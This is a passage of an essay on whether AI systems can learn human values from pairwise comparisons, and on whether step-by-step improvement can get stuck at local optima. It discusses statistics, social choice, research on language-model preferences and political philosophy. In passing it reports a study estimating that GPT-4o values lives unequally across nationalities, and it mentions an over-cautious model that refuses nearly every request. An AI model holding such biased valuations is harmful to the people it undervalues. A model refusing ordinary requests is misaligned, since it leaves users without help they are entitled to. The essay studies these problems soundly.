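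The mathematician Lester Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that the data determine the gaps exactly when, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. If residents compare trams with trams and buses with buses, but never a tram with a bus, the AI will have two separate rankings and no way to combine them. If they compare trams with buses but the trams win every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the data show that trams are better but not by how much.

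Ford's condition is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on local comparisons in the strict sense. A series of small steps can connect a cheap tram line to an expensive one, but there may be no such series from a tram to a bus, in which case someone has to compare two quite different plans.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a third option doesn't affect how people choose between the first two. According to Stanford's teaching slides *Whose Preferences?*, this assumption is useful because the model has to learn only ten scores to rank ten options, which have more than 3.6 million possible orderings. The slides show where the assumption fails with the example of researchers reviewing conference papers. A reviewer who has already read two similar papers may lose interest in a third, and an exceptional paper can make the next one look mediocre. Judgements also change with workload,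 so the model fits overworked reviewers worse than those with time to spare. An AI trained on the overworked reviewers' comparisons would treat some of what they care about as noise.

### Measuring how much better an option is

The gap between two options' scores in the Bradley–Terry model measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which can be quite different from how much better that option is. Nearly everyone would choose £10 over £9.99, so the model would put a very large gap between them, although they differ by a penny.

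In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure strength of preference using comparisons between gambles. Suppose a resident prefers the tram to the bus and the bus to the car-free centre. We can assign the tram a utility of 1 and the car-free centre a utility of 0, then ask her to choose between the bus for certain and a gamble between the other two plans. If she is indifferent when the gamble has an 80% chance of the tram, the bus has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Moving from the car-free centre to the bus therefore raises her utility four times as much as moving from the bus to the tram.

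Their theorem gives the conditions under which this works for all her choices. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. If she prefers one plan to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and third must be exactly as good to her as the second. And if she prefers one gamble to another, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both must not change that preference. If she meets these conditions, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

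The tram has a utility of 1 because it is the best of the three plans, but it could be far from ideal. Suppose someone later proposes an underground railway, and the resident is indifferent between the tram for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the underground and the car-free centre. The underground then has a utility of 2, because half of 2 is 1, and the other utilities stay the same. People can keep extending the scale upwards as they think of better plans, without ever defining a top.

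This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that comparisons can produce only an order and that measuring distances requires an ideal. But her answers depend partly on how she feels about risk, so a cautious resident may give the bus a high utility just because it is certain. The theorem also assumes that she can compare every pair of gambles, so it gives no evidence that people can compare every pair of plans.

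### How errors add up along a chain

People's votes vary by chance, and a chain of comparisons combines the errors of all its links. If 100 residents compare A with B and 73 choose A, the typical random error in the estimated gap is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 0.23. Over three such links the errors partly cancel, so the typical error grows only by a factor of √3, to about 0.39. The true gap between A and D could plausibly range from 2.2 to 3.8, so A would beat D 90% to 98% of the time, which is still a useful prediction.

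Using the same 300 votes to compare A and D directly would reduce the random error to about 0.27. But direct comparisons become less informative as options get further apart. If two plans had a gap of 10, only about one vote in 22,000 would go to the worse plan. A poll of 1,000 people would almost certainly be unanimous, so the council couldn't use it to estimate the size of the gap. A chain of ten links with 100 votes each could estimate it to within about 0.7. Local comparisons can therefore measure differences so large that nearly everyone would vote the same way in a direct comparison.

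Bias builds up along a chain much faster than random error, because it pushes every judgement in the same direction. Suppose the council changes the bus network in 100 small steps. Each step adds some service that residents value at 0.1, but also raises fares by an amount too small for anyone to take into account, which makes residents 0.15 worse off. Each step seems to improve the network by 0.1 but actually makes it 0.05 worse, so after 100 steps the network seems 10 better than the original but is 5 worse. If residents took everything into account, they would choose the original network more than 99% of the time. With 100 votes on each step, the random error over the whole chain would be only about 2, compared with a bias of 15.

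The council could discover this mistake by asking residents to compare the first network with the last, because the difference in fares would be obvious. An AI that learns from small steps should therefore occasionally ask people to compare outcomes that are many steps apart. This is a reason not to rely only on local comparisons, but the longer comparisons don't require an ideal either, since residents would still be comparing two actual networks.

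The longer comparison would not remove some biases. If nobody knows that diesel fumes are giving children asthma, residents will misjudge the diesel network whether they compare it with a similar one or a very different one. More votes would make the AI more confident in the wrong answer. In that case, the council needs better-informed judges, because neither a longer chain nor a longer jump would correct the error.

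### Comparisons that don't fit together

A simple chain also can't be used to check whether residents' judgements are consistent, because three gaps between four plans will always fit some set of scores perfectly. To test the scores, the council needs comparisons that form a loop, so that it can calculate the gap between the same two plans by two routes.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, for measuring how inconsistent such comparisons are. It gives each option a score, choosing the scores that minimise the sum of squared differences between their gaps and the margins people reported. If people have compared every pair equally often, each option's score is its average margin over all the options, counting a margin of 0 over itself.

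Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, but A beats C by only 0.5. A's score is (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, B's is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, and C's is (−0.5 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.5.

| Pair | Reported margin | Margin from the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The squares of the reported margins add up to 2.25, and the squares of what is left over after fitting the scores add up to 0.75. No set of scores can therefore account for a third of the squared total. The order is clear, because A beats both of the others and B beats C, but the margins are inconsistent. Going from A to C through B gives a margin of 2, while comparing them directly gives 0.5. If C had instead beaten A by 1, all three scores would be 0 and would account for none of the total.

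Jiang and colleagues call the amount left over a "certificate of reliability". They think it is as important as the ranking, because an algorithm will produce a ranking from almost any data. They also distinguish inconsistencies among closely ranked options from those that affect the whole ranking. Food lovers' comparisons might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all food lovers agree that the second group is better than the first. An AI could then trust the ranking between the groups but not within them.

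If people have compared only some of the pairs, every group of three may look consistent even when a longer loop is not. For example, the first of six plans could beat the second, the second could beat the third, and so on, with the sixth beating the first. Someone who checked only part of this loop would find a consistent ranking. Local comparisons are particularly prone to this problem because they leave most of the distant pairs untested.

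Jiang and colleagues tried their method on six films from Netflix's ratings data. They compared only ratings that the same customer had given in the same month, because scores drifted over the years. When they recorded only which film each customer had rated higher, 30% of the squared signal fitted no ranking. When they used the average difference in stars, this rose to 77%. How reliable a ranking looks can therefore depend heavily on how researchers turn people's opinions into comparisons. *Witness* and *October Sky* were especially hard to place, and the researchers advise against trusting their order.

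### When the disagreement is between people

A cycle can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a third of residents rank the tram first, the bus second and the car-free centre last. Another third rank the bus first, the car-free centre second and the tram last. The rest rank the car-free centre first, the tram second and the bus last. Every resident has a consistent ranking, but two-thirds prefer the tram to the bus, two-thirds prefer the bus to the car-free centre, and two-thirds prefer the car-free centre to the tram. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

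The Bradley–Terry model would give the three plans equal scores and predict an even split between any two of them, which would be wrong for every pair. One person's judgements can form the same kind of cycle if they compare plans on several criteria, such as cost, speed and air quality, and prefer whichever plan in each pair wins on more of them.

Idealising the residents would remove the cycle if false beliefs about the plans caused it. The cycle might remain if the residents cared about different things, and CEV would then leave the choice to them. A picture of the ideal city would break the cycle only if residents already agreed on how to score the plans.

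Even without a cycle, the method of adding up votes can decide which plan wins. Suppose 60 residents prefer the tram to the bus and the bus to the car-free centre, while 40 prefer the bus to the car-free centre and the car-free centre to the tram. The tram beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40. But the bus beats the car-free centre by 100 to 0, so it wins 140 votes in total and the tram only 120. Both HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry model would rank the bus first.

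If the council dropped the car-free plan, the tram would win by 60 to 40. The choice between trams and buses therefore depends on a plan that comes last, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that this kind of effect does not occur. Either result is defensible. The majority prefers the tram to the bus, but 40 residents think the tram is the worst plan on offer, while nobody thinks that of the bus. The votes do not determine how much this should matter, so someone has to choose a rule before the AI can turn them into a ranking.

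### Options that people cannot rank

In some pairs, neither option seems better, even to a single well-informed person. A resident may have studied the bus and tram plans for weeks and still be unable to say that either is better. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that such plans need not be equally good. Suppose the council adds free wireless internet to the buses, which she regards as a small improvement. If the original plans were equally good, the improved bus plan would be better than the tram plan. If she still can't choose, the original plans were not equally good.

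The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth way in which two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal. In one of her arguments, the tram is clearly better than a terrible bus service, which then improves a little at a time until the choice becomes hard. It would be strange if one extra bus an hour suddenly made the two plans impossible to compare, so they must still be comparable at the end, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

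Critics can reply that small steps sometimes cross a boundary we can't locate, as when someone loses their hair one strand at a time. They can also say that one plan is better but the resident doesn't know which. This second explanation leaves room for an idealised judge who does know. If Chang is right, even the best possible judge would find neither plan better, and a complete ranking would misrepresent what there is to learn.

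An AI that forces people to choose could easily miss the difference. Suppose residents split evenly between the tram and the ordinary buses, and also between the tram and the improved buses, but 95% prefer the improved buses to the ordinary ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the margins are 0, 0 and 3. The best-fitting scores, by the method of Jiang and colleagues, are 1 for the improved buses, 0 for the tram and −1 for the ordinary buses. With these scores, the improved buses should beat the tram 73% of the time, but residents are evenly split. As in the earlier example, a third of the sum of the squared margins fits no ranking, although here no resident has been inconsistent.

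The council could investigate an even split by making small changes. If residents think the plans are equal, a small improvement to one should produce a clear majority for it. If they are badly informed, better forecasts should shift the vote. If neither makes much difference, the plans may be on a par. This would not settle the philosophical dispute, but it would give the AI a reason not to treat every even split as a tie.

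In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes designing AI around such hard choices. The system would work with information about values themselves and use different algorithms for situations in which different things matter. When it faced a hard choice, it would hand the decision to a person. Chang thinks people partly shape their values by how they respond to these choices, so the system would keep learning as their values developed.

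Chang objects that present methods replace values with things that are easier to measure. Amazon, for example, wanted a program that found the best job applicants, but built one that looked for people like its past successful employees. Most of those were men, and the program marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. Chang also doubts that correcting someone's factual beliefs and logic is enough, since this could leave a narcissist unchanged, like the bigot in Armstrong's scheme. Her own proposal would still be hard to carry out, because developers would need some way to represent values as data, and the system would have to distinguish genuinely hard choices from those where it only lacked information.

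Sen's more modest rule lets the council pick any plan that no other available plan beats. If doing nothing is worse than both the bus and the tram, the only clear mistake would be never to choose between them. A partial ranking can also guide a series of choices, but only if the council looks further back than its latest one. Suppose it has the improved buses and switches to the tram, which is no worse. It then switches from the tram to the ordinary buses, which are also no worse than the tram. Each switch looks acceptable when the new plan is compared only with the one it replaces, but the council ends up with a plan that is clearly worse than its first. It can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already given up.

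### Do people's comparisons fit one ranking?

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's pairwise choices can form a cycle. He used five gambles, ordered so that the chance of winning rose as the prize shrank. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so people tended to choose the one with the larger prize. Between the first gamble and the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and many people chose the last. Tversky had picked his eight participants because they had shown signs of this pattern, so the study shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common.

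Later research found cycles to be less of a problem than this suggests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and that severe ones are rare once researchers allow for random variation in people's answers. This helps anyone fitting scores to human comparisons, because a mistake between two nearly equal plans does little harm. But Tversky's gambles are like the rising bus fares. At each small step, people ignored a difference that mattered to them over the whole distance, and many such mistakes can do a lot of harm.

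Ford and colleagues tested whether language models do better when they estimate someone else's preferences. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They then asked about pairs of offers, and how far the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $250 for a room that costs $200, and at most $300 for one that costs $220. The first offer is worth $50 more than its price and the second $80 more, so the second should be better by $30. If the model answers $60 when asked directly how much better the second offer is, no single set of values can explain all three answers. The study also compared direct answers about two offers with the total from a chain of intermediate offers.

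All six models showed large, persistent inconsistencies, mainly between answers to questions about single items and answers to questions about pairs. Asking the same question many times averages out random variation, but it would not remove these disagreements. A developer who mixes the two kinds of question may therefore be fitting one scale to answers that do not share one. The study doesn't show which answers were closer to what the person wanted, or whether any were.

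### Do language models have a single ranking of their own?

Language models increasingly supply the comparisons that developers use to train other models, so it matters whether their judgements form a ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that they do, and more so as models become more capable. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They made each model choose the outcome it preferred from a pair, and asked in both orders, usually ten times.

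They fitted the answers with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the value a model places on an outcome varies around an average, *μ*, with a spread, *σ*, that can differ between outcomes:

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. The fit improved steadily with the models' general ability. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin toss. The models' preferences between gambles also came closer to those that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would predict. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

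These results are impressive, but they cover the easiest part of the problem. Most random groups from such a varied list contain outcomes that are far apart in value, and it would be surprising if a capable model preferred a kayak to avoiding an asteroid strike. In people, cycles appear mainly among options that are close in value, so a low overall rate of cycles is weak evidence that a model ranks close options consistently.

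The method also hides cases in which a model has no preference between two outcomes. Some models always chose the answer labelled "A", or always "B", regardless of the order of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the test gives no way to state, and count it as an even split. They found that this made the utilities fit the remaining answers much better, which supports their interpretation. But a model might produce the same pattern if it treated the outcomes as on a par, or if the question were meaningless to it. Since the test allows only "A" or "B", it can't show that the models' rankings are complete.

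The most controversial finding from Mazeika and colleagues is their estimate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this rate without asking the model to make that trade. For each country, they fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, which gives the utility of saving *N* lives, and then calculated how many lives in each country would have equal utility. Because of the logarithm, small differences in utility become large differences in numbers of lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in *b* means a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in that gap would double or halve the rate.

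Later tests suggest that these rates are not stable. Mazeika said, in a remark quoted by a commenter in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The dataset includes more than 1.2 million choices. Broad orderings between different kinds of outcome held when the task changed, but rankings of similar outcomes often didn't, and the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47.

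Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries, on questions that ranged from which had "better vibes" to which had a higher life expectancy. They checked 300 combinations of model, question and pair of tasks, and found a significant change in preferences in 37% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, was also the most sensitive to the task, with significant changes in 33 of its 60 combinations, compared with 15 for the smallest model.

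Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held up under translation, rewording and long stretches of unrelated computer code, but they had not varied the model's task. The two studies are fairly compatible if a model ranks outcomes consistently within each task, and its rankings across tasks agree on large differences but not on small ones. An AI that used comparisons from one task to act in another could then get the general order right but make serious mistakes about trade-offs.

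A consistent ranking also need not motivate a model to act. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then asked them to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The models were told that success would bring about either an outcome they ranked high or one they ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised found no reliable difference in the quality of the work, although it did change in response to other cues. A model's choice of an outcome in a test is therefore weak evidence that it will work towards that outcome.

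Even a perfectly consistent ranking could be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with another language model using profiles from the American census. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This suggests that developers can combine consistency with many different values, so consistency is weak evidence that a model's values are good. The assembly's own verdicts were not guaranteed to fit a single ranking, because they came from votes on separate pairs.

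### Learning without a single score

Developers don't have to force inconsistent comparisons into one score. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Because this model doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent a cycle.

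The training then treats answering as a game between two players, each trying to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. The aim is a way of answering that no rival could beat more than half the time. If one answer beats all the others, as the tram does by 60 votes to 40 in the earlier example, the method chooses it, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would have chosen the bus.

If pairwise preferences form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of answers. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. The AI should give A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Compared with an even split, A does 10 percentage points better against B and 30 points worse against C. The mixture includes B three times as often as C, so these differences cancel, and people prefer A to the mixture half the time. The same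 is true of B and C, so no single answer does better than the mixture.

This shows that an AI can learn from comparisons without an ideal outcome or even a ranking. The method suits a chatbot, which answers similar questions many times and can vary its answers, but it suits the council less well. If residents' preferences among the three transport plans formed a cycle, the council would have to draw lots under this method, with odds that depended on the margins. Residents might accept that as a fair way to end a deadlock, but the AI would not have determined which plan was better. The AI would also struggle to plan decades ahead, because weighing a small chance of a very good outcome against a large chance of a fairly good one requires some measure of how good each would be.

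## Whether step-by-step improvement gets stuck

Step-by-step improvement can also get stuck when the comparisons contain no cycles. Even if residents compare plans consistently and judge every pair correctly, the council could improve its transport every year for thirty years, then find that one of its early improvements had ruled out a much better system.

### The objection from the mountain range

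John Rawls thought a picture of the perfectly just society should "guide the course of social reform". The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that reformers might need one because fixing one injustice at a time may "retard", "stall" or "permanently block" movement towards overall justice. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, quotes both and agrees about the danger, but doubts that a picture of perfect justice would remove it.

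Philosophers usually explain the danger of getting stuck with a mountain range in which height stands for justice. A walker who always goes uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which mathematicians call a local maximum. Every step from there leads down, so the walker stops, even if there is a far higher mountain across the valley. Sen's point that we can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest doesn't help the walker, who needs to know where to go.

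The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed this picture in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Societies with similar institutions are neighbours on his map. Because institutions affect one another, whether a reform is good depends on what else a society has done, and the map has many hills and valleys. Without these interactions, the ground would rise smoothly to a single summit. Gaus (2018) says the book's main theme is that social philosophy studies complex systems. D’Agostino (2018), in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, likewise traces Gaus's case against ideal theory to the complex relations among the factors that define a political ideal. A walker might want a map of the whole range because of the hills and valleys, but Gaus thinks they also make it impossible to draw one.

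### Three ways that two reforms can interact

Step-by-step improvement can go wrong even with only two possible reforms. Suppose the council could close the town centre to cars, add a lot of buses, or do both.

| What the council does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Closes the centre to cars | 8 |
| Adds buses | 8 |
| Does both | 15 |

If the council only closes the centre to cars, shoppers have no way in. If it only adds buses, they sit in the same traffic as the cars and cost a lot to run. A council that considers one reform at a time will reject both and stay at 10.

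Now suppose it could halve the bus fares or double the number of routes.

| What the council does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Halves the fares | 12 |
| Doubles the routes | 12 |
| Does both | 7 |

The bus company can afford either reform, but both together would bankrupt it. Barrett calls this "combinatorial complexity", meaning that we can't find the effect of two reforms by adding up their separate effects. In his own example, opening a country's borders might make it more just, and so might generous welfare programmes, but doing both might overload the programmes.

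This table is less of a problem for small steps than it looks. The council goes wrong if one committee approves halving the fares while another approves doubling the routes, each comparing its reform with the present network. If the council halves the fares first and then compares the next step with the network it now has, it will see that doubling the routes would lower the score from 12 to 7. It will then stop at 12, the best score in the table.

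The order of reforms can matter too. Suppose the council wants to add both bus lanes and a tram line to the bridge.

| First reform | Score | Second reform | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes | 12 | Tram line (blocked) | 12 |
| Tram line | 11 | Bus lanes | 20 |

If the tram comes first, the council can pave the track so that buses can share it. If the bus lanes come first, thousands of passengers will depend on them and fight any plan to close the bridge for two years to lay rails. Barrett calls this "transitional complexity". One cause is lock-in, where a change creates groups with the power and the motive to defend it. Another is backlash, where people work to reverse a change, as many Americans did with Prohibition.

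Barrett points out that Gaus's map leaves this out because it treats becoming more similar to another society as moving towards it. A town with bus lanes is more similar to the town that scores 20 than today's town is, but it is further from becoming that town.

Pairwise comparison can handle all three tables if people compare the right things. In the fares example, the council should compare whole packages, and would then choose either reform alone. In the car-free example, it should compare doing both, which scores 15, with doing nothing, which scores 10. In the bridge example, it should compare whole paths. If the council needs eight years to raise the money for its second reform, the tram path is 1 point behind in each of those years and 8 points ahead in every year afterwards, so its total catches up by the end of the ninth year.

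The council might fear that the second reform will never happen. If *p* is the chance that it does, the tram path has an expected final score of 11 + 9*p*, which is more than 12 whenever *p* is above one in nine. The council can work this out without an ideal, since 20 is better than 12 even if an underground railway could score 30.

The objection is therefore strong against comparisons that are local or look only at the next step, but it doesn't show that people need anything other than pairwise comparisons. A defender of ideals could reply that the best possible package is the ideal under another name. That is fair if the council compares every package it could ever reach, since Barrett defines the ideal as the most just arrangement with a feasible path from here. But the council would then discover the ideal at the end of its comparisons, and it can gain a great deal by comparing only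 a few packages.

### The cost of comparing whole packages

The number of packages doubles with every reform the council adds to its list. Ten possible reforms make 1,024 packages, 20 make about a million, and 30 make about a billion. The council could find the best package with a knockout tournament, which takes one fewer comparison than there are packages. At one comparison a minute, day and night, the tournament would take 17 hours for ten reforms, two years for 20, and over 2,000 years for 30. Order makes this worse, because the council could carry out ten reforms in more than 3.6 million orders.

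An AI could make most of these comparisons itself after learning from a smaller number, but only if it learned how the reforms interact. Suppose it instead scored each reform separately and added the scores. In the car-free example, each reform alone takes 2 points off the present score, so the AI would predict 6 for both together, but the true score is 15. In the fares example, it would predict 14, but the true score is 7.

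The number of packages is manageable if reforms interact only in small groups. If 20 reforms fall into five separate groups of four, each group has 16 packages and the council has only 80 to consider. This may well work for a town, where library opening hours have little to do with bus fares. Barrett expects it to work less well for a whole society. The effect of an employment law depends on whether workers can afford to quit, which depends on health care and the rest of the safety net. The cost of those depends on education.

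Packages also become harder to judge the more they differ from present institutions. Barrett takes this argument from Gaus, who calls the problem "error inflation". If economists expect a higher minimum wage to cause unemployment and it doesn't, they can correct their model. Nobody can correct a model of market socialism in this way before a country tries it. Until then, a mistake about one institution leads to mistakes about every institution that depends on it. As a rough illustration, if the council has a 90% chance of being right about the effect of each reform and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 35% chance of being right about all ten reforms in a package.

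Anyone who aims for an ideal faces the same problem, usually to a greater degree, because the ideal society tends to be the one least like our own.

### What a search by comparison can find

Mathematicians who work on optimisation study a simpler form of this question. Suppose the council wants to find the best bus fare between £0 and £3, and that value to residents rises steadily up to the best fare and falls steadily after it. The council asks residents to compare £1 with £2. If £2 is better, the best fare is above £1, so the council can rule out the lowest third of the range. It then picks two fares that divide the remaining range into thirds and asks again. After ten correct comparisons, it will know the best fare to within about 5 pence, even though nobody had any idea of it at the start.

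Noise in residents' votes only slows the search. If the peak is smooth, the loss from a slightly wrong fare grows with the square of the error. So when two fares are half as far from the best fare and half as far apart, the difference in their value is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many votes. Finding the exact fare would take a very large number of votes, but the council can stop earlier because small errors in the fare hardly matter.

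This method can fail badly when there is more than one peak. Suppose the council charges £1.50, which is better than any similar fare. A fare of 10p would cost more to collect than it brought in, and passengers would still have to queue to pay it. Free buses would need no ticket machines or inspectors, and people could board through every door, so they might be better than buses at £1.50. A council that changed the fare by a few pence at a time would never find this out, but it could with a single comparison between a £1.50 fare and no fare.

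No finite number of comparisons guarantees finding the highest peak if the peaks can be anywhere, because a narrow one could always lie between the options that people have compared. Specifying an ideal does not solve this problem, because to describe the best fare, someone would first have to find the highest peak by the same search. Starting from several very different places does help. The council could ask one team to improve the present network, another to begin with free buses and a third to begin with trams, then have residents compare the three results.

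### Living without a distant target

Gaus thinks we know our own neighbourhood on the map fairly well and know little about the rest. Reformers therefore face what he calls "The Choice" between making fairly certain improvements nearby and giving some of them up to pursue an ideal that they may have misidentified. The "tyranny" in his book's title is that reformers who keep choosing the ideal may make their society less just for the sake of something that turns out not to be there.

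His argument puts defenders of ideals in a difficult position. If the ground rises smoothly to one summit, people can reach it by walking uphill, without knowing where it is. If the ground is very uneven, they need to know where the summit is but have little chance of finding out. The argument is weaker when the ground is only moderately uneven. In the car-free example, the better package is two reforms away, and the council can learn a lot about it by visiting other towns. People in this position need to be able to judge options a few steps away, but they don't need to know the ideal.

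Barrett thinks complexity undermines both approaches. People who only fix immediate problems ignore how their fixes interact. People who aim for an ideal have to predict which distant societies are possible, which of those is the most just, and which steps today lead towards it. He doubts that anyone can do any of these with enough confidence to justify giving up a definite improvement. The last is hard even for someone who knows the ideal, because a step towards it can provoke a backlash that moves society further away.

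He suggests that reformers should instead make their institutions more "progressive", meaning better at improving. A progressive society can try many solutions, keep those that work, drop the rest and learn from both. The council could close the centre to cars every Sunday for a year before deciding whether to rebuild the streets. It could also strengthen the bridge when it adds the bus lanes, so that the bridge could carry rails later. Suppose the extra cost lowers the score from 12 to 11.5 but keeps the future score of 20 possible. The council should pay for the stronger bridge if it thinks the tram has at least a 6% chance of following, since 11.5 + 8.5 × 0.06 is just over 12.

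This seems the best general answer to the objection, because the council can protect its options without knowing which one it will want. But the council still has to make long-term guesses about which options are worth protecting, and the guess that it might one day want a tram is a modest, provisional target. Flexibility can also do harm. If a society can easily reverse its decisions, it can undo improvements such as the abolition of slavery as well as mistakes. A progressive society therefore needs to hold on to some of its improvements, and it needs some standard for deciding which ones.

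Pattison answers that an ideal would need updating as conditions changed. This is somewhat persuasive, because AI systems will themselves change the society the ideal describes as they take on more responsibility. But a target can be useful even if it later changes. For example, a council that keeps the bridge free for a tram may still benefit from that decision when someone invents a better kind of tram.

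He uses the image of climbing out of a pit to make a different point, that developers learn more by studying the worst outcomes than by imagining the best. Developers publish "system cards", documents that report, among other things, how well a model resists people who try to make it misbehave. They also run contests in which users pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Neither method involves a perfect model. Similarly, Pattison suggests that people may understand human injustice better through a film like *Milk* or a book like *Just Mercy* than through a theory of perfect justice.

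The image is much less helpful for deciding what to do at the rim. The over-cautious model that refuses nearly every request has left the pit, but nobody would want to stop there. Pattison also relies on the steady improvement of language models since the early ones. We would expect this if the method could go on improving them indefinitely, but also if it were going to get stuck, since progress can be steady until shortly before it stops.

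### If the best futures are a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that getting stuck on a fairly high hill could be a disaster. They measure the value of futures on a scale where human extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible" future, one we would reach only if things went exceptionally well, scores 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores more than 0.5. The scale is based on gambles, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a future scores less than 0.5, we should prefer a gamble with even odds of extinction and a best feasible future to having that future for certain.

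They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would expect this to score well above 0.5, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could easily score far less. Its people might own conscious computer programs and treat them as tools. They might have settled one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives would have been billions of times better. They might fill their world with machines that feel bliss when what matters is friendship and achievement, or pursue achievement when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, without saying which of these views are right, that a single mistake could lose most of the available value and that many different mistakes are possible.

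They illustrate this with a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score above about 0.48. Most futures therefore have less than a tenth of the value of the best ones, even though they score reasonably well on most factors.

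If this is right, a society is unlikely to reach a near-best future by accident, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it would have to aim for one deliberately. That doesn't mean it needs an ideal endpoint to guide it. Step-by-step improvement can get stuck when there are many peaks, but their model has only one, however narrow the target. Raising any factor raises the product, so a society that improved one factor at a time would never get stuck. Suppose four factors are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, for a total of about 0.066. Raising the weak factor to 0.2 would double the total, while raising one of the others to 1 would add only a ninth. People who judged ordinary pairwise comparisons correctly would therefore choose to improve the weakest factor first.

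The harder problem is that people may misjudge which steps are improvements. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that the inhabitants of a deeply flawed future might be entirely content with it, and even design their children to be content. For example, people in a small, happy society would not feel the absence of the billions who might have lived. An idealised judge might notice such a mistake, but a description of the ideal outcome would help only if the person who wrote it had already avoided the mistake.

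Some of the mistakes would also be hard to undo. Whoever first settles other star systems may claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever have. If they divide those resources badly, later generations may have no way to fix it. The bus lanes on the bridge raise the same problem on a far smaller scale.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. Allowing for such futures would bring back the problem of interacting reforms. Suppose one factor is a civilisation's size and another is the average quality of its lives. If that average is −0.5, increasing the size from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the total from −0.1 to −0.45. Growth would be an improvement only after the society had made its lives worth living, so the order of changes would matter.

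How much getting stuck matters also depends on how value grows with resources. Some moral views hold that twice the resources, used equally well, can produce twice the value. On these views, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can seem fanatical, since they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who find that absurd may think there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that a good local optimum already comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with such a limit also make a near-best future hard to reach. On some of them, for example, good and bad things are counted separately, so even a small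 share of bad things spoils an otherwise excellent future.

Their argument applies only to moral views that can rank every pair of prospects. Someone who agrees with Chang that some options are on a par might think many excellent futures are neither better nor worse than one another. That would make it harder to say how much we lose by reaching one of them instead of another, though it would not show that the target is wide.

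### Aiming for a place with good roads out

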